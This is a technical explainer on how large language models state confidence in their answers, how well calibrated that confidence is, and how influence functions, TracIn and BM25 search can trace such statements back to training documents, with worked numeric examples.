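# Tracing the verbalized confidence of large language models to their training data

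## Verbalized confidence and the question of its origin

Verbalized confidence is a large language model's statement, in words or as a number, of how likely its own answer is to be correct. A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical parameters set by training on very large collections of text. People and software act on its confidence statements. A reader may check an answer given with "60%" confidence but not one given with "99%", and an automated system may pass low-confidence questions to a human. Models often state more confidence than their accuracy warrants. Training-data attribution methods, which score training examples by their contribution to a given model behaviour, offer one way to find out where that stated confidence comes from.

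### Asking a model how sure it is

A common way to elicit verbalized confidence uses two prompts. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used it in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* for TracVC, their method for tracing confidence statements to training documents. For example, the question might be where Charles Babbage was born, an illustration from Podolak and Verma's *Read Your Own Mind* (2025). The first prompt contains the question and an instruction to give only the answer. The model might output "Cambridge". The second prompt is "Provide the probability that your answer is correct", with an instruction to give only a number between 0.0 and 1.0. If the model outputs 0.8, that number is its verbalized confidence. Babbage was born in London, so the model would have given a wrong answer with 80% confidence. In symbols, the confidence is c ~ M(q,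 a, p), where the model M generates c from the question q, its own answer a and the confidence prompt p, by the same process that generates all its other text.

The stated 0.8 is separate from the probability that the model assigns to its answer tokens. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gave "Cambridge" 0.55 and "London" 0.30, it would have computed those values whether or not anyone asked about its confidence, and the 0.8 it later writes need not match them.

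Agreement across repeated samples is another signal. To measure it, one samples the answer several times with some randomness and counts how often each meaning occurs. In Podolak and Verma's illustration, five answers are "Cambridge" and two are "London". The entropy of that tally, a measure of its spread, is 0.86 bits. It would be zero if all seven answers were identical.

These signals can differ widely on the same questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. Cacioli measured how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one (0.5 is random guessing). Stated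 confidence scored 0.554, and the entropy of the first answer token scored 0.701. Ten repeated samples scored 0.999, but Cacioli counted the correct samples, which requires an answer key, so that figure overstates how well agreement among samples would work in practice.

Podolak and Verma make a fairer comparison, using 270 questions and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B. Agreement across ten samples scored 0.88, while confidence stated without prior reasoning scored 0.56. When they made the model write 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning before it answered, the score for stated confidence rose to 0.80. TracVC's prompts forbid any explanation, so TracVC studies stated confidence in the setting where, on this evidence, it is least informative.

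### Calibration and its error

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model attaches 0.45 to a hundred answers, about 45 of them should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence, takes in each bin B the gap between mean confidence and share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

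ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |share correct in B − mean confidence in B|

Ten invented answers, of which six are right, show the arithmetic.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.055 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The sum is 0.24, an average mismatch of 24 percentage points, nearly three quarters of it from the most confident answers.

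A known weakness of this measure is that a model could state 0.6 for all ten of these answers and have an error of zero, even though its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model minimizes its expected Brier score only by stating the true probability that each answer is right.

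### How well calibrated current models are

In the first studies of verbalized confidence, Lin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to state calibrated percentages, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models remained overconfident across different ways of asking.

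Recent models vary in how well calibrated their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a task of filling gaps in proofs, and considers no other tested model's calibration respectable.

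Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On clean material, the model gave 123 answers with confidence between 90 and 100. Its mean confidence in those answers was 98.5, but only 82.9% were correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same material and mildly overconfident where the evidence was buried.

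How overconfident a model appears depends heavily on the choice of questions, so no single figure describes it. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, updated in September 2026, covers 2,500 expert-written questions. It lists a calibration error of 39 points for its top entry, which has 54.8% accuracy, and 20 points for the runner-up, which has 46.5%. This error is the root of the mean squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. When the benchmark first came out, errors exceeded 80 points. But its organisers admitted only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly, so a level of confidence that suits ordinary questions is far too high there. Claude Opus 4.6, which was if anything underconfident in ConfidenceBench, has an error of 46 points in the leaderboard row that a wiki article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, identifies as its thinking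 version.

The social setting of a question also affects calibration. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions within invented relationships, such as an employee who wants to impress a boss. Calibration varied drastically between relationships, with errors of up to 44%.

Smaller changes of wording have much less effect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including verbalized confidence, on 11 models. They phrased the answering instruction in ten equivalent ways, kept the question the same and measured how much the confidence changed. On their robustness scale, where 1 means no change, verbalized confidence scored 0.99 on the question set SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA. These figures show little instability in verbalized confidence, although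 the abstract of a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026), calls confidence estimates "often unstable under prompt perturbation".

Xia and colleagues found that verbalized confidence hardly varies with the answer. They sampled ten answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared confidence across groups with confidence inside a group. A perfect estimator scores 1 on this sensitivity measure in their simulation, while verbalized confidence scored 0.03 and 0.07. In the Babbage question, "Cambridge" and "London" would get almost the same number, although at most one of them can be right. Standard calibration tests miss this because a confidence statement can pass them without carrying any information about the particular answer it accompanies. In the simulation, an estimator that used only the difficulty of the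 question had an ECE of 0.01 and an area under the curve of 0.83, but a sensitivity of zero.

### Where a model could meet statements of confidence

A model learns to produce such numbers in training. In the first stage, pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied body of text. That text includes forum posts whose writers are "90% sure", weather forecasts, and court reports full of "probably". Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in public text collections and found that their frequency varies with the kind of writing. "100" appears very often in newspaper articles, frequently in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty, and "50" is much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific preprints.

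Supervised fine-tuning continues the same prediction task on example requests and answers, to teach the model to respond to users. These examples could include explicit requests for a probability followed by a number, or just many answers in an assured tone. Ulmer and colleagues found that words that strengthen a claim outnumbered words that weaken it in three of four public fine-tuning datasets, all except Tülu 3, though in most of the datasets the largest group of confidence markers was ambiguous. A version of Tülu 3 was used to fine-tune the OLMo 2 models that TracVC examines.

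Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model has marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. If the plainer answer usually wins over the hedged one, the model learns to hedge less. There is evidence that reward models, which score answers in this kind of training, favour answers that sound certain. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, typically against the known solution of a mathematics problem. The program does not check any stated confidence, so training reinforces whatever confident or doubtful phrasing the model used on the way to a correct solution.

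These later stages are together called post-training, and they appear to worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after post-training. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, all six had a larger calibration error afterwards; for Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 0.17 to 0.41. The absolute values look worse than those above partly because the test asks about all four options of each question, three of which are wrong. The paper also found that models gave an answer 18 points more confidence, on average, when it appeared as their own output than when a user supplied it. However, the percentages were already poorly calibrated before post-training, with errors between 0.17 and 0.52, so post-training is not the only cause.

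### The question, and why it needs open data

Methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data use two quantities, the loss and the gradient. The loss measures how badly the model predicted a piece of text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on some text and moves all parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Every training document affects the model through these steps, so attribution methods compare or combine gradients to estimate which documents mattered for a given output.

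Podolak and Verma remark that there is no consensus on what a verbalized confidence represents. The model might in effect be sampling its own range of answers, recalling similar training examples, or guessing. Xia and colleagues turned the second possibility into a testable question. When a model gives "Cambridge" a confidence of 0.8, did it learn to do so mainly from documents about the subject, such as a biography of Babbage, or from documents on any topic in which people state how sure they are? In the latter case, a model could learn the usual numbers and phrases of confidence without learning when they are justified.

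Searching for those documents requires access to the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training data of GPT, Claude or Gemini, and Ulmer and colleagues had to count words in substitute collections without knowing whether the models they tested had been trained on them. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for every training stage of its OLMo models. Xia and colleagues list Dolma v1.7 as the pre-training corpus of the OLMo models they studied, and name the datasets used for fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. They also included a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for which only the post-training data is public.

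Because of this restriction, the study uses OLMo models from 2024 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, while most of the recent calibration results concern much newer commercial systems. Findings about where an OLMo model's confidence statements come from apply to GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 only by analogy.

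## What it means for a training example to influence an output

Tracing a stated confidence of 0.8 to training documents requires a definition of influence. Most attribution methods start from the leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's behaviour if it were retrained without one training example. Suppose the model writes 0.8 after "Cambridge" with probability 0.40, and a second model, trained on the same data minus one biography of Babbage, writes it with probability 0.39. Leaving out the biography then lowers the probability by one percentage point. Measuring this effect for every document would take one full training run per document, which is impractical for a large language model. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model, without retraining.

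### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into modern machine learning, and the derivation here follows theirs. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples, θ the list of all the model's parameters, and L(z, θ) the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss:

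R(θ) = (1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Giving one example z a small extra weight ε changes the training objective from R(θ) to R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the term for z in the average, which amounts to removing the example, while setting it to +1/n adds a second copy.

Next, find how far the minimum moves. Call the shift Δ, and write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters satisfy

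∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The old parameters were at a minimum too, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0, and for a small shift ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes the curvature of the average loss, that is, how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. If one drops products of two small numbers, the condition becomes HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

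Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Finally, the chain rule turns the shift in the parameters into a change in the output. Let x be the traced output, the text whose origins one seeks. Its loss changes by about ∇L(x, θ̂)ᵀΔ, the dot product of its gradient with the shift (multiply entry by entry and add). With ε = −1/n, this gives

loss on x without z − loss on x with z ≈ (1/n) × I(z, x)

I(z, x) = ∇L(x, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

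I(z, x) is the influence score. A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on the traced output, so z made that output more likely. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign. Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign in front because it measures the effect of giving an example more weight, which lowers the loss if the example is helpful. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's "confidence", which there means the probability of a prediction, not a number the model states.

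A toy model illustrates the formula. Its only parameter is the confidence it states. Its three training documents contain the confidences 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and the loss on each document is half the squared difference between the parameter and the document's number. Training sets the parameter to the average, 0.7. For the document with 1.0, the gradient is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing this document would shift the parameter by (1/3) × (−0.3) = −0.1, to 0.6. Retraining without it actually gives 0.55, the average of 0.5 and 0.6. The predicted shift has the right direction but is a third too small, because removing one of three documents is not a small change. With 1,000 documents, it would be 0.1% too small.

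The Hessian matters more in a model with many parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training examples. A document has little effect if it pushes on a parameter whose value the rest of the data strongly constrains. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked for the training images that had helped it recognize a particular test image of a 7. When they left out H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful. The full formula showed that many of the harmful images were 7s that were, for the model, very different from the test image. Influence also depends on the length of a document's gradient. Documents that the model predicts badly have long gradients and can have a large influence, while a document whose every word the model predicts with high probability has almost none.

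### Assumptions, and what happens when they fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of R, that the loss curves upward in every direction (so that H has an inverse and the minimum is unique), and that the change in weight is small. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, meets these conditions with a penalty on large parameters. For such a model, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also tested a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, whose training had not converged. Its loss did not curve upward in every direction, so they added a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian, which is called damping. Predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86, but they measured the actual changes by retraining from the existing parameters, not from scratch.

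The first two assumptions fail for large language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different settings of the billions of parameters fit the data equally well. Post-training adds another difficulty because each training stage has its own objective, so the final parameters do not minimize any single average loss. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore restricted their analysis to pre-trained models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

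The failure of these assumptions is the best-known theoretical objection to influence functions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the gap between influence scores and actual leave-one-out retraining to five sources:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum than retraining from the finished parameters.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, which real retraining does not.
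- Retraining a model that has not converged mostly just continues its training, and this changes the model for reasons unrelated to the removed example.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software computes H⁻¹ only approximately.

On every neural network tested, including a two-layer transformer language model, the different starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the gap. The straight-line approximation and the inexact H⁻¹ contributed far less.

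From this they concluded that influence functions answer a different question, and answer it accurately. They call the quantity behind it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Take the finished parameters θˢ, and look for nearby parameters θ that minimize the sum of three terms:

(average mismatch between the predictions of θ and θˢ on the training data) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The mismatch term, a Bregman divergence, is essentially the training loss with the model's own predictions in place of the true answers. By construction, the finished model minimizes the objective when ε is zero, so the model no longer has to have been trained to convergence. The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it were made to unlearn z while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their current values. The estimate uses the influence formula with H replaced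 by G + λ times the identity matrix, where G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is a version of the Hessian that never has negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the result as the exact influence on the PBRF.

Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with all three kinds of ground truth on images of handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss.

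| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, so individual figures in the first two columns are noisy, but the contrast with the PBRF column is clear.

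Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, but it may not be enough for tracing the origin of a confidence statement, which is a historical question. A high score shows that the finished model would be less likely to state 0.8 if it were adjusted slightly to fit a document less well. This does not show that the model would have been less likely to do so if it had never been trained on the document. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and leave open how well the PBRF captures the training process. If a model learned to write high numbers during such a reorganisation, a local estimate could miss the documents responsible.

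### Approximations for large models

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues handled models of up to 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer as independent of the others, which reduces the Hessian to one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient at each token is a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient with respect to its outputs. EK-FAC assumes that these two vary independently, so the block can be factored into two smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of almost 17 million rows with two matrices of 4,096 rows each. The eigenvalue correction keeps the principal directions of these small matrices but uses the layer's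 full gradients to re-estimate how much the gradient varies along each direction.

EK-FAC thus leaves out any interaction between layers. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention parameters, through which tokens exchange information, and scored only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. To check the result, they computed the PBRF for an 810-million-parameter language model and five outputs. EK-FAC tracked the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, an older and much slower method, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. The training sequences that the plain dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to the output.

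One uses EK-FAC to compute H⁻¹∇L(x) once per traced output, then takes its dot product with the gradient of each candidate document. Most of the compute goes to the candidates' gradients, and computing them for an entire pre-training corpus would take as much compute as pre-training itself. Grosse and colleagues therefore used each candidate's gradient to score many traced outputs at once. To hold hundreds of the outputs' gradients in memory, they stored each gradient matrix as a sum of only 32 products of two vectors, a low-rank approximation that caused negligible error in the scores.

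Random projection compresses the documents' gradients too. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. The dot products of these lists roughly equal the original ones, but every score contains some random error. Pan, Ye and colleagues write in *Daunce* that methods based on random projection often lose accuracy, though they make this point to motivate a rival method. Their method fine-tunes many slightly perturbed copies of a model and scores a training example by how closely its loss rises and falls with the loss on the traced output across those copies.

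TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does without the Hessian altogether. It follows the course of training and makes no assumption about where training ends. One step of plain gradient descent on document z changes the parameters by −η ∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate, the size of the step. The loss on x therefore falls by about η ∇L(x, θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ). Adding this up over every step that used z would give the document's total contribution. Since nobody stores the parameters after every step, TracIn adds it up over K saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θ_K:

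TracIn(z, x) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(x, θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ)

TracIn requires neither a minimum of the loss nor a matrix inverse. However, it does not account for how later training steps may undo or build on what the model learned from z. With a single checkpoint, the sum reduces to the dot product of two gradients, which is the influence function with the identity matrix in place of H.

The gradient cosine divides this dot product by the lengths of both gradients. It lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on how closely the gradients' directions agree. Researchers usually divide by the lengths because a few documents with exceptionally long gradients would otherwise dominate the scores, and Sindlinger and colleagues normalize their scores for the same reason. However, dividing also discards information about how strongly each document pushed the model's parameters.

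These scores can disagree even for a model with two parameters. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) for the traced output, (4, 0) for document A and (1, 1) for document B, and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 8.

| Score | Document A | Document B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1×4 + 1×0 = 4 | 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 | A |
| Gradient cosine | 4 / (√2 × 4) = 0.71 | 2 / (√2 × √2) = 1 | B |
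| Curvature-corrected | 4/1 + 0/8 = 4 | 1/1 + 1/8 = 1.125 | A |

B's gradient points in the same direction as the traced output's, so its cosine is 1. A still has the higher curvature-corrected score, because its gradient on the first parameter is four times as large as B's, and the loss curves eight times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first, which cancels most of B's contribution there. The dot product also ranks A first, but it agrees with the corrected score only by luck. Swapping the two entries of the Hessian lowers A's corrected score to 0.5 and leaves B's at 1.125, so the dot product then has the order wrong.

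Normalization can reverse the order even when a method corrects for curvature. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models learn grammar, divides the corrected score by the curvature-adjusted length of the document's gradient. With the original Hessian, A then scores 1 and B scores 1.06. Cosine and other normalized scores therefore rank documents by how closely their gradients align with the output's, regardless of the gradients' size, and not by their leave-one-out effects.

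### A score is relative to a measured quantity

So far the score has predicted a change in the loss on the traced output. The chain rule works equally well for any other quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the formula in this general form. A document is influential only with respect to the quantity being measured. The number a model states, such as 0.8, can't be that quantity because a tiny shift in the parameters usually doesn't change it. The probabilities from which the model draws the number can be used instead, since they vary smoothly.

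For a confidence statement, there are several candidates, and each answers its own question.

| Measured quantity | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole exchange | −log P(question, answer, confidence prompt and 0.8) | Which documents made this whole text easier to predict? |
| Loss on the confidence tokens | −log P(0.8), given everything before it | Which documents made the model more likely to write 0.8 here? |
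| High minus low confidence | log P(0.9) − log P(0.3), given everything before them | Which documents made the model favour high confidence over low? |

The loss on the whole exchange is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. If the exchange has 40 tokens and the stated confidence takes up three of them, the other 37 terms concern Babbage, Cambridge and the wording of the prompt. The user wrote most of those 37 tokens. Tokens to which the model assigns low probability have larger gradients, but the sum gives the confidence no special weight. A biography of Babbage could therefore score highly just because it makes the question easier to predict, without affecting the stated confidence at all.

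Restricting the loss to the confidence tokens removes this problem. The question and answer still serve as context, but documents no longer score higher for helping the model predict them. Grosse and colleagues measure influence this way, on the log-probability of a completion given its prompt. The score still mixes influence on the form of the reply with influence on the confidence level it expresses. Suppose the model writes 0.8 as the three tokens "0", "." and "8". A document that taught it to answer such prompts with a decimal would get a high score, even though it would also have made 0.3 more likely.

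Measuring a document's influence on the difference between two possible replies cancels what the replies have in common. The formula is linear, so this influence equals the document's influence on the first reply minus its influence on the second. A document that teaches the decimal format might score 0.5 on both the reply "0.9" and the reply "0.3", so its influence on the difference would be zero. A boastful forum post with scores of 0.2 and −0.1 would have an influence of 0.3. Sindlinger and colleagues use such contrasts, as do Dai and colleagues, on pairs of sentences that differ in a single property. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kowal and colleagues, who found that the ordinary loss brings up documents related to generic concepts in the traced text instead of the trait of interest. The analyst must choose the pair, however, and contrasting 0.9 with 0.3 may not give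 the same documents as contrasting 0.9 with 0.8.

None of these quantities depends on whether the answer was right. A document that pushes the model towards 0.9 improves its calibration on questions it answers correctly and worsens it on the others. To look for the sources of overconfidence, one could average the high-minus-low difference over many questions that the model got wrong. Dai and colleagues similarly average over several hundred sentence pairs per grammatical phenomenon, so that the score reflects the model's general preference and not its behaviour on one sentence.

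### Random seeds and groups of documents

Two training runs on identical data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or read the data in a different order. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) for the objection that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to this randomness. In the invented example above, changing only the random seed could move the probability of writing 0.8 from 0.40 to 0.39. Comparing just two runs cannot separate this noise from the effect of removing the biography.

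One way to define a training example's effect is as an average over many random seeds. Another is to fix the seed and data order and consider only the example's effect in the run that took place. The fixed-seed definition suits questions about a released model, which comes from one run, but the result may not hold for a second model trained by the same recipe.

The influence of a group of documents on confidence is harder to estimate. The predicted effect of removing the group is the sum of the predictions for each document, but real effects do not add up this way. Suppose the toy model is trained on ten documents, five of which state 1.0 and five 0.5. It learns the average, 0.75. The formula predicts a fall of 0.025 for each removed document that states 1.0, and so a fall of 0.125 for all five. The true average of the remaining documents is 0.5, a fall twice as large. When several documents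 teach the same thing, removing one has little effect as long as the others remain.

Large models seem to learn much of their behaviour from such overlapping sources. Grosse and colleagues plotted influence scores for eight outputs of their 52-billion-parameter model and found no training sequence whose addition would raise the log-probability of any of these outputs by as much as 1, although each output contained far more information than that. They concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many examples collectively. Models probably learn to attach a high number to an answer in the same way, since this habit doesn't depend on one rare document. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the straight-line approximation rises sharply as a larger share of the data is removed, and Koh and Liang had earlier left open the question of how whole subpopulations affect a model.

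A ranking can still be useful if it identifies a group of documents that matters, even when its scores misjudge the size of the group's effect. Researchers can test this by removing the top-ranked documents together and retraining. Dai and colleagues did this with language models of about 67 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they scored every training sentence, set aside those that contained the phenomenon itself, and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They repeated this for five random initializations and gave each retrained model the same initialization and data order as its original. For all 15 phenomena and all five initializations, grammatical accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points,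 with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that merely shared words with the test material reduced accuracy less than removing the top-ranked sentences.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) reports a smaller test of the same kind. Its method measures influence in reverse, by training the model briefly towards and away from the traced output and checking which training examples' losses change most. Removing the top 20, 50 or 100 examples from a corpus of literary texts and retraining raised the loss on the traced output more than removing examples chosen by keyword search or by two other methods. This result is based on four generated texts. Both studies used models far smaller than OLMo 7B, and neither examined stated confidence.

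### Errors that build up along the training run

TracIn and related methods, which follow the course of training, escape the assumption of convergence, but they have errors of their own. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured these errors against a version of the leave-one-out effect that seeds cannot disturb. They removed a document from the one update in which the model had read it, replayed all the other updates in the same order, and recorded the change in the final loss. The established estimate of this quantity, SGD-influence, is

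η × ∇L(x, θ_T)ᵀ × [product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over all later steps t] × ∇L(z, θₛ)

where s is the step at which the model read z, θ_T are the final parameters, I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the Hessian of the examples read at step t. The product in brackets carries the effect of the document through the rest of training. TracIn has no such term.

SGD-influence, like TracIn, assumes plain gradient descent. Developers almost always train with AdamW, an optimizer that averages gradients over recent steps and divides each entry by its typical recent size, so a document's effect on the parameters is no longer proportional to its gradient. Deng and colleagues derived a corrected estimate, AdamW-influence, and compared how well it and SGD-influence rank documents. The table gives the rank correlation of each estimate with the measured effect for the two language models, at the lowest and highest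 learning rates tested.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Matching the optimizer improved every result, but the ranking for Llama remained poor at the higher learning rate. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation at each step. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the training steps that follow the document. In their small image classifiers, the corrected estimate ranked examples from the last few updates almost perfectly, and earlier ones less well.

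If this pattern holds for larger models, influence estimates should be more reliable for examples used in the final steps of fine-tuning than for web pages used early in pre-training. The experiments cover single training runs of models with at most about 1 billion parameters, so they do not show how the error changes across the training stages of a model such as OLMo 2. They also do not test the gradient cosine at a single final checkpoint, a score that leaves out the later updates, the rescaling by AdamW and the length of the gradient.

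## Finding candidate documents in a very large corpus

Ranking all training documents by their influence on a stated confidence of 0.8 requires one gradient per document. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes 16 GB at two bytes per entry, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026). C4, a collection of English web text that is small for a pre-training corpus, has 365 million passages. Storing a full gradient for each would take about 5.8 million terabytes.

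Discarding each gradient after scoring it saves the space, but then one has to compute them all again for the next confidence statement. Heo and colleagues needed about a quarter of a second per fine-tuning example to compute and compress the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia B200 processor. At that rate, a billion documents would take the processor almost eight years. Using only some of the parameters makes each gradient smaller, but the model still has to process every document.

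One way around this problem is to search the corpus for documents that share words with the traced output, and compute gradients only for those. The other is to compute every document's gradient once, compress it heavily, and search the compressed gradients.

### Searching by words

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents against a query. It ignores word order and gives credit for each query word that a document contains, with more credit for rare words:

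BM25(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words t of the query Q. Here f is the number of times t occurs in document D, |D| is the document's length in words, and L is the average document length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare t is in the corpus, where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain t. Some versions multiply the score by k₁ + 1, which does not change the ranking.

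The parameter k₁ sets how much repeating a word matters. At zero, a word counts the same however often it occurs. At higher values, repetition matters more, but the fraction always stays below 1. The parameter b sets how strongly the formula penalizes long documents, from 0 (not at all) to 1. In TracVC, Xia and colleagues kept the default values of the search software Elasticsearch, k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

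Take a corpus of three invented documents:

- A: "Babbage was born in London"
- B: "Babbage studied at Cambridge and held a chair at Cambridge"
- C: "I am about ninety percent sure"

The query is "Babbage born Cambridge", from the question about Babbage's birthplace and the model's wrong answer. The documents average 7 words in length. "Babbage" occurs in two of them and has an IDF of 0.470, while "born" and "Cambridge" each occur in one and have an IDF of 0.981.

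| Document | Length | "Babbage" | "born" | "Cambridge" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.242 | 0.505 | 0 | 0.747 |
| B | 10 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.547 | 0.729 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scores slightly higher because it is shorter. Without the length penalty (b = 0), B would score higher, 0.827 to 0.659, and with k₁ = 0 the two would tie. The formula does not account for A contradicting the model's answer.

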